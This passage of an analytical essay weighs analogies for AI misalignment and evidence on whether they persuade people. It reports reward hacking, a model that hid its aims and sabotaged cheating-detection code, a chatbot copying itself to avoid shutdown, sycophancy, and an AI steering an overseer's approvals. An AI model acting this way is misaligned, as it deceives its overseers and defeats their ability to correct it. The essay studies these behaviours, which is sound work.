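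Pope thinks rapid progress is possible, either because AI systems speed up AI research or because they gather new data to train on. He considers the second route riskier because data shape a system's values more than its architecture does. But he thinks developers can study both routes as they go. He lists eight methods for making models behave well and eleven technical advances that made them more capable, and he expects few serious clashes between the two. His main exception is methods that depend on a network's internal structure. He points out that researchers could test this by picking a method and an advance at random and measuring whether the advance makes the method less effective.

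Pope's objection is the most damaging to the strong form because it gives a specific cause for the one example of a sudden jump. But Soares's mechanism, in which training improves planning without correcting goals, doesn't depend on how humans got ahead. Pope's essay removes the historical evidence for suddenness and leaves the mechanism to be tested separately.

The other reply is that AI systems may also discard some of what they learn. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, a page from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, compares the language models of 2024 to people who can't form new memories. Such a model retains what it learned from its training data but not what a user told it yesterday. If developers found a good way to keep what millions of copies learn while working, the models' abilities might rise quickly. Pope could answer that each new model already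 gets far more computing power than the last, so the gain would be much smaller than the one culture brought humans. The argument would then be about the size of this gain, which neither side can learn from the fossil record.

### Nobody was supervising evolution

In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a book review for the legal site Lawfare, Kraus (2025) objects that natural selection had no engineer who could stop the process, check its progress, run tests and make changes. He adds that no companies were trying to turn our ancestors into useful products while complying with laws such as the European Union's AI Act. Pope makes a similar argument in *My Objections to “We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*. Selection couldn't discourage a taste for ice cream before ice cream existed, he argues, but developers who see a model doing something unwanted can penalise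 it.

This counts against the middle form, since supervision is a relevant difference between the two processes. It also challenges the strong form's premise that nothing corrects a system's goals as it becomes more capable. But supervision helps only with faults that the supervisors can recognise. The fix for CoinRun worked because Langosco and colleagues knew that the coin's position caused the problem. Someone who didn't know that would have seen nothing wrong with the system's behaviour.

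According to Kraus, Yudkowsky and Soares answer in their book that a system people can safely test differs from one that could kill everybody if the test failed. They compare relying on such tests to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it worked on Earth. Kraus objects that they never explain why the division between the two kinds of system should be so sharp. He suspects they assume that machine intelligence will leap ahead after some threshold, much as human intelligence surpassed that of chimpanzees.

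If so, the answer to Kraus depends on the same jump that Pope tried to explain away. Without that jump, developers could do as Kraus suggests and use each generation of systems to help make the next one safe. The problem would still arise gradually, because a system can learn to recognise tests long before it could threaten anyone.

### Differences that make the problem worse

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent differs from natural selection, but they argue in their book's supplement that the most important difference makes human-like kindness less likely in machines. Natural selection had to specify an entire brain through the genome, which holds little information. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each taking two bits to record, for a total of roughly 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive.

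They think this is partly why some people are honest. Looking like a good friend helped our ancestors survive, but a complete guide to when lying is safe would not have fit in a handful of genes. Genes that made people actually care about their friends were a much shorter solution. Gradient descent adjusts billions of numbers directly and can store many conversational patterns, so it has less need for a short solution. A model can learn to predict what a loyal friend would say without becoming loyal, just as it can predict what drunk people say without getting drunk.

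The argument is plausible, but it is a problem for the analogy, because the same narrow channel helps explain why selection never gave people a direct concern for their genes. Hubinger and colleagues had already noted that training has no such limit. A wider channel makes it easier to instil a complicated goal or a convincing imitation of one, and we can't tell from human history which will happen.

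Yudkowsky and Soares can still argue that evolution and AI training both blindly adjust a system's insides until its outward behaviour scores well. That similarity supports little more than the weak form. They themselves advise readers to use biological analogies carefully and narrowly.

### The opposite lesson

Evolution has also served as a reason not to worry about AI. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, argue that people confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate. The two went together in our ancestors, they say, because cleverness helped violent primates rise in their groups and reproduce. But intelligence is only a means of reaching goals, and the goal of survival came from natural selection, which AI systems never went through.

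Zador and LeCun support this with examples of other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males fight over mates. Orangutans live mostly alone, and only the males compete for dominance. Zador and LeCun infer that the desire to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. They suggest that a species descended from elephants might never have imagined that smart machines would want to take over.

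This is a good argument against assuming that a machine must share our ambitions. But it also assumes that AI systems will have whatever goals we set for them, which contradicts the middle form. The examples of ice cream and contraception are about systems that end up with goals nobody chose, not about dominance. Such a system could do a lot of harm in pursuing its goal without aiming to rule.

A system may also resist being switched off without having a survival instinct, since staying on helps with almost any goal. Boudry and Friederich mention this reply, which goes back to writers such as Bostrom, but set it aside as outside their subject.

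Even prominent researchers blur the difference between the two explanations. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) describes how Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a story about a chatbot facing shutdown and concluded, "They want to survive like we do." The researchers running the test had instructed the chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs, and the shutdown message explained how it might copy itself to another server. When the magazine asked Hinton whether the model had a survival instinct, he answered in terms of subgoals. That claim differs from the one his story suggested and doesn't depend on a comparison with animals.

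### Wild and domesticated machines

Another answer to Zador and LeCun is that AI systems do undergo natural selection, as Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Since selection usually produces selfish creatures, he expected competition between companies and between countries to favour systems that deceive people and seek power.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection, but point out that dog breeding does too. Breeders have favoured obedient and gentle dogs for many generations, and have often killed aggressive ones or stopped them from breeding. The result is the opposite of selfishness. They argue that Hendrycks's conclusion depends on selection being blind, whereas people decide which AI systems to copy, change or abandon. GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. *Selective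 breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* makes a similar objection to the book's argument about training.

Competition between companies need not change this, because its effect depends on what customers and regulators reward. Aviation became much safer while airlines competed, and serious security failures at Pan Am before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, since it has far more uses and its makers understand it less well. But selection isn't blind just because the people doing it don't understand the mechanism. Breeders worked for centuries without knowing about DNA, although their experiments sometimes went wrong, as when varieties of potato turned poisonous.

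Boudry and Friederich caution that a domesticated system isn't necessarily safe. People breed fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. They also agree with Hendrycks about one case. If AI systems "go feral", copying themselves and competing for resources without human control, blind selection could produce the traits he fears.

Deception is the hardest problem for the comparison with dogs. A breeder can easily see which dogs bite, but a system that understood how people were selecting it could hide the traits that would count against it. Boudry and Friederich reply that this threatens to make the argument circular, since a system must already be somewhat selfish to want to hide anything. The reply works against Hendrycks, whose argument requires selection to create the selfishness, but not if the motive for hiding has another source, such as the reasoning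 about subgoals that Boudry and Friederich left aside. Their paper therefore gives good grounds for doubting that market competition will breed selfish machines, but it doesn't justify Zador and LeCun's conclusion that there is little to fear.

### Evidence from trained systems

Critics argue that we should mostly ignore the evolution analogy now that we have direct evidence about trained systems. Evolution may have been a reasonable guide to how such systems turn out twenty years ago, but researchers have since trained many of them and observed the results. Similarly, someone estimating how many people will die in a particular war can start from the average of past wars, but she should mostly ignore that average once she knows who is fighting and with what weapons.

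The CoinRun experiments were an early example. In another test from the same work, Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to that corner. These results directly support the weak form, using a machine instead of a species. They also support one part of the middle form, that systems with quite different goals can earn the same score. But the researchers deliberately built the coincidences into the training levels, so the results can't show how often ordinary training goes wrong.

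Some critics argue that the mouse behaved consistently, because training had strengthened its habit of going to the upper right corner and it kept going there. On their view, this looks like a failure only to someone who thinks of the cheese as the real goal. This is a reasonable description of what happened in the network, but it would not reassure a developer who wanted the mouse to find the cheese. To predict the result, she would have had to know which habit she was strengthening, and she could not tell that from the scores.

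A sceptic can still say the mouse went wrong because it was too simple to understand what its trainers wanted. Evolution remains the better example against that objection.

In November 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a study of a much more capable system. The researchers taught a language model some ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a test program stop early and report success. They then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training runs, choosing ones they knew were open to these tricks. As they expected, the model learned to cheat.

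When the model learned to cheat during training, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked about its goals, half of its responses included reasoning about how to appear well behaved while hiding other aims. It also tried to sabotage code for detecting cheating 12% of the time when they asked it to work on that code. After standard safety training based on conversations, it behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved in more complex tasks.

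Changing the instructions worked better. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated almost every time, but the other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. They think the model had learned from human writing to associate cheating with other bad conduct, and that permission to cheat broke this association.

This study is better evidence for the middle form than anything in biology, because the tasks came from a real company's training and the model picked up harmful tendencies that it wasn't rewarded for. The evidence is still limited because the researchers supplied the tricks and chose tasks where those tricks would work. And if their explanation is right, the cause has no counterpart in evolution, because our ancestors didn't start out with stories about what sort of person cheats. The study therefore supports the middle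 form's conclusion but gives little support to its premise that training goes wrong for the same reasons as natural selection.

The study doesn't support the strong form, although the change was abrupt. The misbehaviour appeared when the model learned to cheat, and the researchers didn't find that a leap in general ability caused it. To test the strong form, they would have to track a system's goals as its abilities grew and it gained options it never had in training.

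## Whether the comparisons persuaded people, and what loose ones cost

The objections to the three comparisons don't settle whether the comparisons led anyone to take AI failures more seriously, because an argument's strength doesn't determine whether it persuades people. Citations are the easiest evidence to find, but they show only that a writer found an idea useful, not whether it persuaded readers. For instance, OpenAI opened a post about reward models with Goodhart's law, and Hubinger and colleagues used evolution to explain their technical terms.

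When economists or lawyers start working on AI because they recognise one of their own problems in it, that is stronger evidence that the comparison persuaded them, since the work takes up their time. Even so, they may have found an interesting puzzle without becoming more worried. Showing that a comparison changed people's beliefs would require giving two groups the same argument, one with the comparison and one without, and asking both for their views before and after. No published experiment seems to have done this for Goodhart's law, the principal-agent problem or evolution, although a few studies come close enough to be informative.

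### An invitation to economists

Economics has been good at drawing in people from outside AI. Goodhart himself has published on machine learning, and Carlier and Davidson got several contract theorists to discuss AI with them. The principal-agent problem also became part of a government funding programme in 2025, when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched a fund for alignment research with a coalition that includes Canadian and Australian public bodies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million.

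The fund invited proposals in economic theory, among other fields. In its agenda for economists, AISI models alignment as a game between a human principal and an AI agent, and refers applicants to Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's 2018 paper for ways to treat alignment as an incomplete contract.

One group of questions concerns what a strategic AI system would choose to reveal. The agenda points to a model by the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, in which one party can steer another without hiding the method. Suppose that 30% of an AI system's plans are safe, and that its overseer approves a plan only if she thinks it at least 50% likely to be safe. If the system recommended only the safe plans, she would approve 30% of all plans. If it instead recommended every safe plan and three-sevenths of the unsafe ones, it would recommend 60% of all plans, and half of those would be safe.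 As long as the system stuck to this rule, she would approve everything it recommended, even if she knew the rule. AISI asks whether people could get more information out of such a system, for example by limiting the form of its messages.

Other questions come from the differences between AI systems and the agents in economic models. In most of these models, the sender of a message has fixed preferences. But developers can retrain an AI system after seeing what it reports, so a system that knows this might report differently to avoid retraining. AISI also suggests studying cases in which both sides reason imperfectly but the principal is much more limited than the agent. In 2020 Carlier and Davidson could find only two papers with a principal less rational than the agent, and economists can now win grants to study this gap.

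The programme shows that officials expected economists to be useful, but not that the comparison convinced the officials that AI was dangerous. They may have believed that already and then looked for people with relevant skills. UK AISI gives one funding total for all disciplines, so we can't tell how much went to economists. A grant of up to £1 million is also a good reason to apply, even for someone who doesn't think AI is dangerous.

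### One word, several meanings

Economists and AI researchers can cooperate without agreeing on what an agent is. In 1989 the sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer described a similar arrangement at a zoology museum in Berkeley, California, whose scientists had relied on amateur collectors in the early twentieth century. Both groups used maps with the same outline of the state, but the collectors' maps showed trails and campsites while the scientists' showed ecological zones. Star and Griesemer used the term "boundary objects" for such shared things, which each group can use in its own way but everyone recognises well enough to work together.

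Similarly, machine-learning researchers, economists and lawyers each mean something different by "agent", but they can all work on how to detect hidden actions without agreeing on a definition.

A shared term causes trouble when the work depends on a part of its meaning that the two fields don't share. An economist might predict a system's behaviour from the reward it is offered, forgetting that training changes what the system pursues. A colleague from machine learning might not notice the mistake, because the prediction sounds like something she would say. AISI reduces this risk by listing the differences next to the models it borrows.

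### Half a point on a ten-point scale

The largest of the experiments on readers took place on the blog Slate Star Codex. In September 2016 Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote the blog, was trying to write a persuasive essay about AI risk and wanted to know whether any existing essays were better. He invited his readers to take part in the *AI Persuasion Experiment* (2016), and about 3,000 did. The last digit of each person's birth date determined which of five essays they read. Four were about AI risk, and the fifth, a placebo, was about whether we live in a simulation.

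Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* reports that readers' concern about AI risk rose by an average of 0.5 points on a scale of 1 to 10. The four AI essays did better than the placebo, but the differences among them were not statistically significant. *AI Persuasion Followup Survey* (Alexander, 2016) found that about two-thirds of the effect remained a month later. People who had known only a little about the subject became 0.8 points more concerned, but there were too few of them to be sure the difference from the rest was real.

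Some of the rise may have come from politeness. A commenter suggested that people are more willing to endorse a claim when someone has just tried to convince them of it, particularly a writer they like. Alexander had worried about something similar, so he asked only half of the participants for their views beforehand. The other half had no earlier answer to change, and their results were much the same. This is reassuring but doesn't rule out politeness, because most people can tell that an essay about AI risk is meant to persuade them. Alexander's readers were also unusually familiar with the debate about AI risk. Only about 2% had never heard of it, and 60% already knew it fairly well.

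The four essays differed in style and emphasis but had similar results, which is some evidence that the choice of explanation matters less than writers tend to think, though not that it never matters. One essay, by Lyle Cantor, told a parable about a machine that turns everything into paperclips, then assumed the reader would expect a clever machine to see that this goal was stupid. One reader didn't expect this, felt talked down to and stopped reading. Cantor explained that he had been trying to answer the most common objection, and the same passage might have helped a reader who held it.

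### Field's survey of experts

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried something similar with specialists. He emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors of papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part, a response rate of about 10%. They rated nine statements on a five-point scale, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". Then they read one of four passages, assigned at random, and rated the statements again:

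- Stuart Russell, a well-known AI researcher, on why it is hard to make machines want the right things
- Bill Joy's warning about the dangers of new technology in general
- Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid scenario of the near future
- a WIRED article about the malicious use of AI, which avoided the subject of extinction and served as a baseline

Concern rose slightly after the readings, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the passages had similar effects. Field takes this as a sign that experts' worldviews are coherent and hard to shift.

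The survey was probably too small to show whether the passages persuaded people. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each passage. Answers to a typical statement had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, so the final answers of two groups that size would have to differ by about 0.7 points to stand out from chance. Alexander's half-point effect on a scale of 1 to 10 is equivalent to about 0.2 on a scale of 1 to 5. Comparing each person's answers before and after is more sensitive than comparing groups, but Field could still easily have missed an effect that size. Also, 77% already agreed, before reading any passage, that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which left limited room for agreement to rise on that important statement.

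None of the passages tested an analogy on its own. Russell's original essay compares a machine that follows its instructions too literally to King Midas, but it also contains technical reasoning and has a famous author. Participants rated his passage more favourably than the other three, but we can't tell whether they were responding to the analogy, the reasoning or his fame.

Field also asked the experts how well they knew four AI safety terms, which did not include Goodhart's law or the other two comparisons. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any goal gives a system reasons to seek certain things, such as staying switched on. According to the abstract, only 21% had heard of it, but in the detailed results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. The results also show that 63% had either never heard of it or had heard of it but knew nothing more. The other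 37% knew at least a little, so at least that many had heard of it.

People who knew the terms better were generally more worried, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. If so, clear explanations could reduce it, but the evidence is thin. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking that the risks are overstated, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the answers. Worry could also lead to familiarity, since worried people have more reason to read about AI safety. About one in ten participants worked on AI safety, most of them recruited through a fellowship in the subject. They would know the terms and be worried even if learning the terms didn't make people worry.

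### What researchers said in conversation

Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed AI researchers in February and March 2022. Gates's *Interviews* covers 97 conversations, 92 of them with people chosen at random from those who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading AI conferences. Five or six months later, 51% said that the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said that it had led them to do something new at work. These figures are high for a single conversation, but Gates had no comparison group, and participants were reporting their own changes of mind to the people who had tried to persuade them.

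*Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI* (Gates, 2022) describes conversations in which Gates asked researchers what they thought of the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The argument is close to Goodhart's law but doesn't use the name, and the researchers were split on whether it was valid.

Some of the researchers themselves raised the comparison with humans, who have alignment problems too, and found it reassuring, much as Hanson was reassured by the modest cost of human agents. Gates answered that most people have far less power than a general AI system would, that developers can still choose how to build such a system, and that it may be far less like people than people are like one another. Gates used evolution only to answer researchers who doubted that a machine could ever match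 human intelligence, arguing that evolution had produced that intelligence once and that human engineers are in many ways more efficient. This supports the claim that such a machine is possible, but leaves open what a trained system would want.

*What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?* (Gates and Burns, 2022), a pilot study separate from the interviews, found that researchers prefer technical material written by their peers. Field attributes this finding to the interviews instead. In the study, 28 conference authors rated introductions to AI safety on how much they liked them, agreed with them and found them informative. A series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, came first. Essays by Ajeya Cotra and Joseph Carlsmith, which are popular with people already concerned about AI, did badly. In their comments, participants asked to hear from AI researchers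 and to see empirical evidence, and many disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fear.

Cotra's essay is the closest these studies come to testing the principal-agent comparison. She asks the reader to imagine an eight-year-old who inherits a company worth $1 trillion and must hire an adult to run it, with no reliable way to tell honest candidates from schemers. The essay's poor rating suggests that such a story may not persuade specialists. This is weak evidence, because the essay also differs from Steinhardt's posts in author, subject and tone. Steinhardt uses analogies too, such as uranium, which does nothing remarkable until there is enough of it.

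The ratings also measured how much readers liked the posts, not whether the posts persuaded them. A commenter observed that Steinhardt barely mentions alignment and makes no explicit claim about human extinction, so readers may have liked his posts because they found little to reject. The commenter guessed that a typical researcher would read them and carry on as before.

### What two reports for governments use instead

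Documents that explain AI failures to officials also show a preference for experiments over stories. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* lists a goal that is "an imperfect proxy for the intended goal" as one cause of misalignment. It illustrates this with an experiment in which feedback on a system's answers made the system better at convincing human evaluators that it was right, but no better at being right, and it doesn't mention Goodhart's law. For goal misgeneralisation, it describes the agent that ran past the displaced coin and leaves out the evolutionary examples of ice cream and contraception.

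*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the statement, published in July. To explain reward hacking, it describes chatbots that learned to pander to users' opinions because developers rewarded them for users' approval. It also describes a system that looked for weaknesses in how its programming work was scored and wrote "let's hack" as it exploited them.

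Bengio and colleagues use comparisons mostly to suggest how people could manage the risks. They note that Boeing and Airbus share safety information even though they compete, and that drug trials start with small, controlled tests. They make one striking comparison from biology, when they fear that some AI systems may become "goal-oriented invasive species in cyberspace". The phrase describes systems that survive and spread without human control, so it is closer to Hendrycks's argument about selection among AI systems than to the argument about trained goals.

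Officials can therefore now get an explanation of both failures without hearing any of the three comparisons. The comparisons may have helped earlier, by keeping people interested in the ideas until researchers had experiments to use instead, or the experiments might have been convincing anyway. The two documents are consistent with both possibilities. The word "proxy" doesn't help us choose between them, because statisticians were using it long before anyone worried about AI.

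A description of a real experiment can also mislead readers. The *International AI Safety Report* says the agent "ignored the coin", which could easily lead a reader to conclude that it never picked the coin up. In the follow-up experiment, such an agent often did.

### Other reasons people came to worry

People were using all three comparisons by 2019, four years before governments held their first summit on AI safety. The comparisons hardly changed in that time, and several other things did, so the comparisons can't by themselves explain the change in how many people listened. They may still have helped people make sense of what they saw.

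What AI systems could visibly do also influenced people's beliefs. Field writes that the release of ChatGPT significantly affected how participants in an earlier, much larger survey saw progress towards human-level AI. Gates describes a similar shift on the forecasting site Metaculus, where the expected date of a weak form of general AI moved sharply closer in April and May 2022, as several impressive models appeared. These beliefs are about when powerful AI will arrive, not whether it will be dangerous, but the two are connected, because someone who thinks general AI will never exist has little reason to care about its goals. In Gates's interviews, people who accepted the argument about alignment usually also expected general AI to arrive at some point.

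In May 2023 many of the field's leading figures also signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement doesn't explain how AI would go wrong, so its influence came mainly from who signed it. Russell's reputation may also partly explain why his passage was rated higher in Field's survey. A commenter on the study by Gates and Burns suggested testing the effect of status by showing people the same texts with the authors' names swapped. Gates agreed that status seemed important but doubted that the team would have the time and money to test it.

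Real incidents may also have persuaded people. Some researchers Gates interviewed said they would need to see such problems in current systems before they considered working on them. They can now find plenty, including the break-in at Hugging Face. Bengio and colleagues made preparing society for AI failures a main part of their agenda this year because misuse and malfunctions had become more common. But incidents can't fully explain the concern, because some of it is older. In a 2016 survey that Gates cites, the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, at 5%.

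These causes are hard to separate because they arrived within a few years of one another and each made the others more noticeable. The timing suggests that opinion moved when it did because of capability, endorsements and incidents more than the comparisons. But comparisons could still affect how people interpret an incident. An official who has read about the break-in knows that AI agents can do things their developers didn't want. She may still wonder why they did it and whether more capable systems would do worse, and a comparison could help her answer those questions or mislead her.

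### Understanding enough to disagree

Yudkowsky and Soares's book brought the evolution argument to a wide audience. Its critics generally understood the comparison but did not accept it as evidence. Hanson could restate the book's central claim in a sentence before arguing against it, and Kraus had to understand the comparison to raise the objection in Lawfare about the lack of supervision.

Helping people understand the claim is a respectable result, since they can't usefully argue about it otherwise, but it is a much smaller one than changing their minds. Reviewers are also a poor guide to other readers, because many of them had opinions about AI risk before they opened the book.

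Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, was a more worrying critic for the book's authors because she takes the danger seriously herself. She complained in her review that many of the book's examples don't quite work and that it leaves important premises unexplained, and she insisted that the details matter. One detail with large practical consequences is whether dangerous behaviour would appear gradually or all at once, and the story about evolution fits both.

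Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz, another blogger who writes at length about AI, both recommended the book despite disagreeing with parts of it. This makes sense if most readers would otherwise have no account of the problem. A general reader, unlike someone designing a training run, is only deciding whether the subject deserves more of her attention, and a rough picture may be enough for that.

### False understanding

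The argument against loose comparisons is that people go on to reason with them. In 1983 the psychologists Dedre Gentner and Donald Gentner asked students about simple electric circuits. Students who pictured electricity as flowing water did better on questions about combinations of batteries, and those who pictured a moving crowd did better on combinations of resistors, which limit the current. A crowd has no obvious counterpart to a battery, but a resistor is like a narrow gate that the crowd must pass through. Two gates side by side let more people through than one, just as two resistors side by side let more current through.

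Someone who learns about AI through the comparison with evolution may overlook what supervision could achieve, and someone who learns about it through the comparison with hired managers may assume that an AI system wants its reward the way an employee wants her pay. Both will feel that they understand the problem, even when they reach a question on which their comparison fails.

Specialists who first hear a poor example may lose interest in the better argument behind it, as the reader of the paperclip parable did. Defenders of loose comparisons can reply that listeners sometimes correct their misunderstanding later.

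In the discussion under Gates and Burns's study, one commenter suggested starting with ideas that fit what researchers already believe, so that they would later be more open to arguments about extinction. Another found this frightening because the method would work just as well for a false conclusion, and feared that people would choose arguments because they were convincing rather than because they were true. The first commenter replied that nobody had proposed saying anything untrue, and that people who think AI is safe were welcome to use the same approach. If everyone did, the commenter argued, the most truthful arguments should win.

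That hope depends on listeners examining the arguments, and people have already used the three comparisons to argue opposite sides. Hanson used agency theory to argue that the losses from AI would be modest. Zador and LeCun used evolution to argue that machines would have no urge to dominate. Familiar ideas made these conclusions easier to accept too. A speaker who relies on familiarity alone therefore has no good answer to an opponent who does the same. Naming the shared feature that the conclusion depends on at least gives listeners something to check.

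In Alexander's experiment, four quite different essays on AI risk had effects too similar to tell apart. If that holds more generally, writers would lose little persuasive force by choosing the more accurate explanation, or by adding the main difference between the comparison and AI. That would weaken a defence people sometimes give for loose comparisons, that more careful ones would persuade fewer readers. AISI includes such a difference when it recommends Carroll's result on linear contracts and immediately warns that the result assumes away severely harmful actions.

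Vague words involve a similar trade-off. Organisations often choose wording that people with different views can all accept, a practice the communication scholar Eric Eisenberg named "strategic ambiguity" in 1984. "Alignment" works this way, whether or not anyone planned it. Bengio and colleagues observe that the word has many definitions, some of them incompatible. A common one covers an AI system's goals and values as well as its behaviour. But scientists still don't know what goals, if any, today's systems have, so in practice most researchers use the word to mean that a system behaves as intended.

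This makes it easier for people who disagree about machine goals to agree on a research agenda, but it also makes misunderstandings likely. A developer might tell a regulator that a model is aligned, meaning that it behaved well in every test. If the regulator had learned the word from the argument about evolution, she would think the developer meant that the model has the right goals, which good behaviour in tests can't establish.
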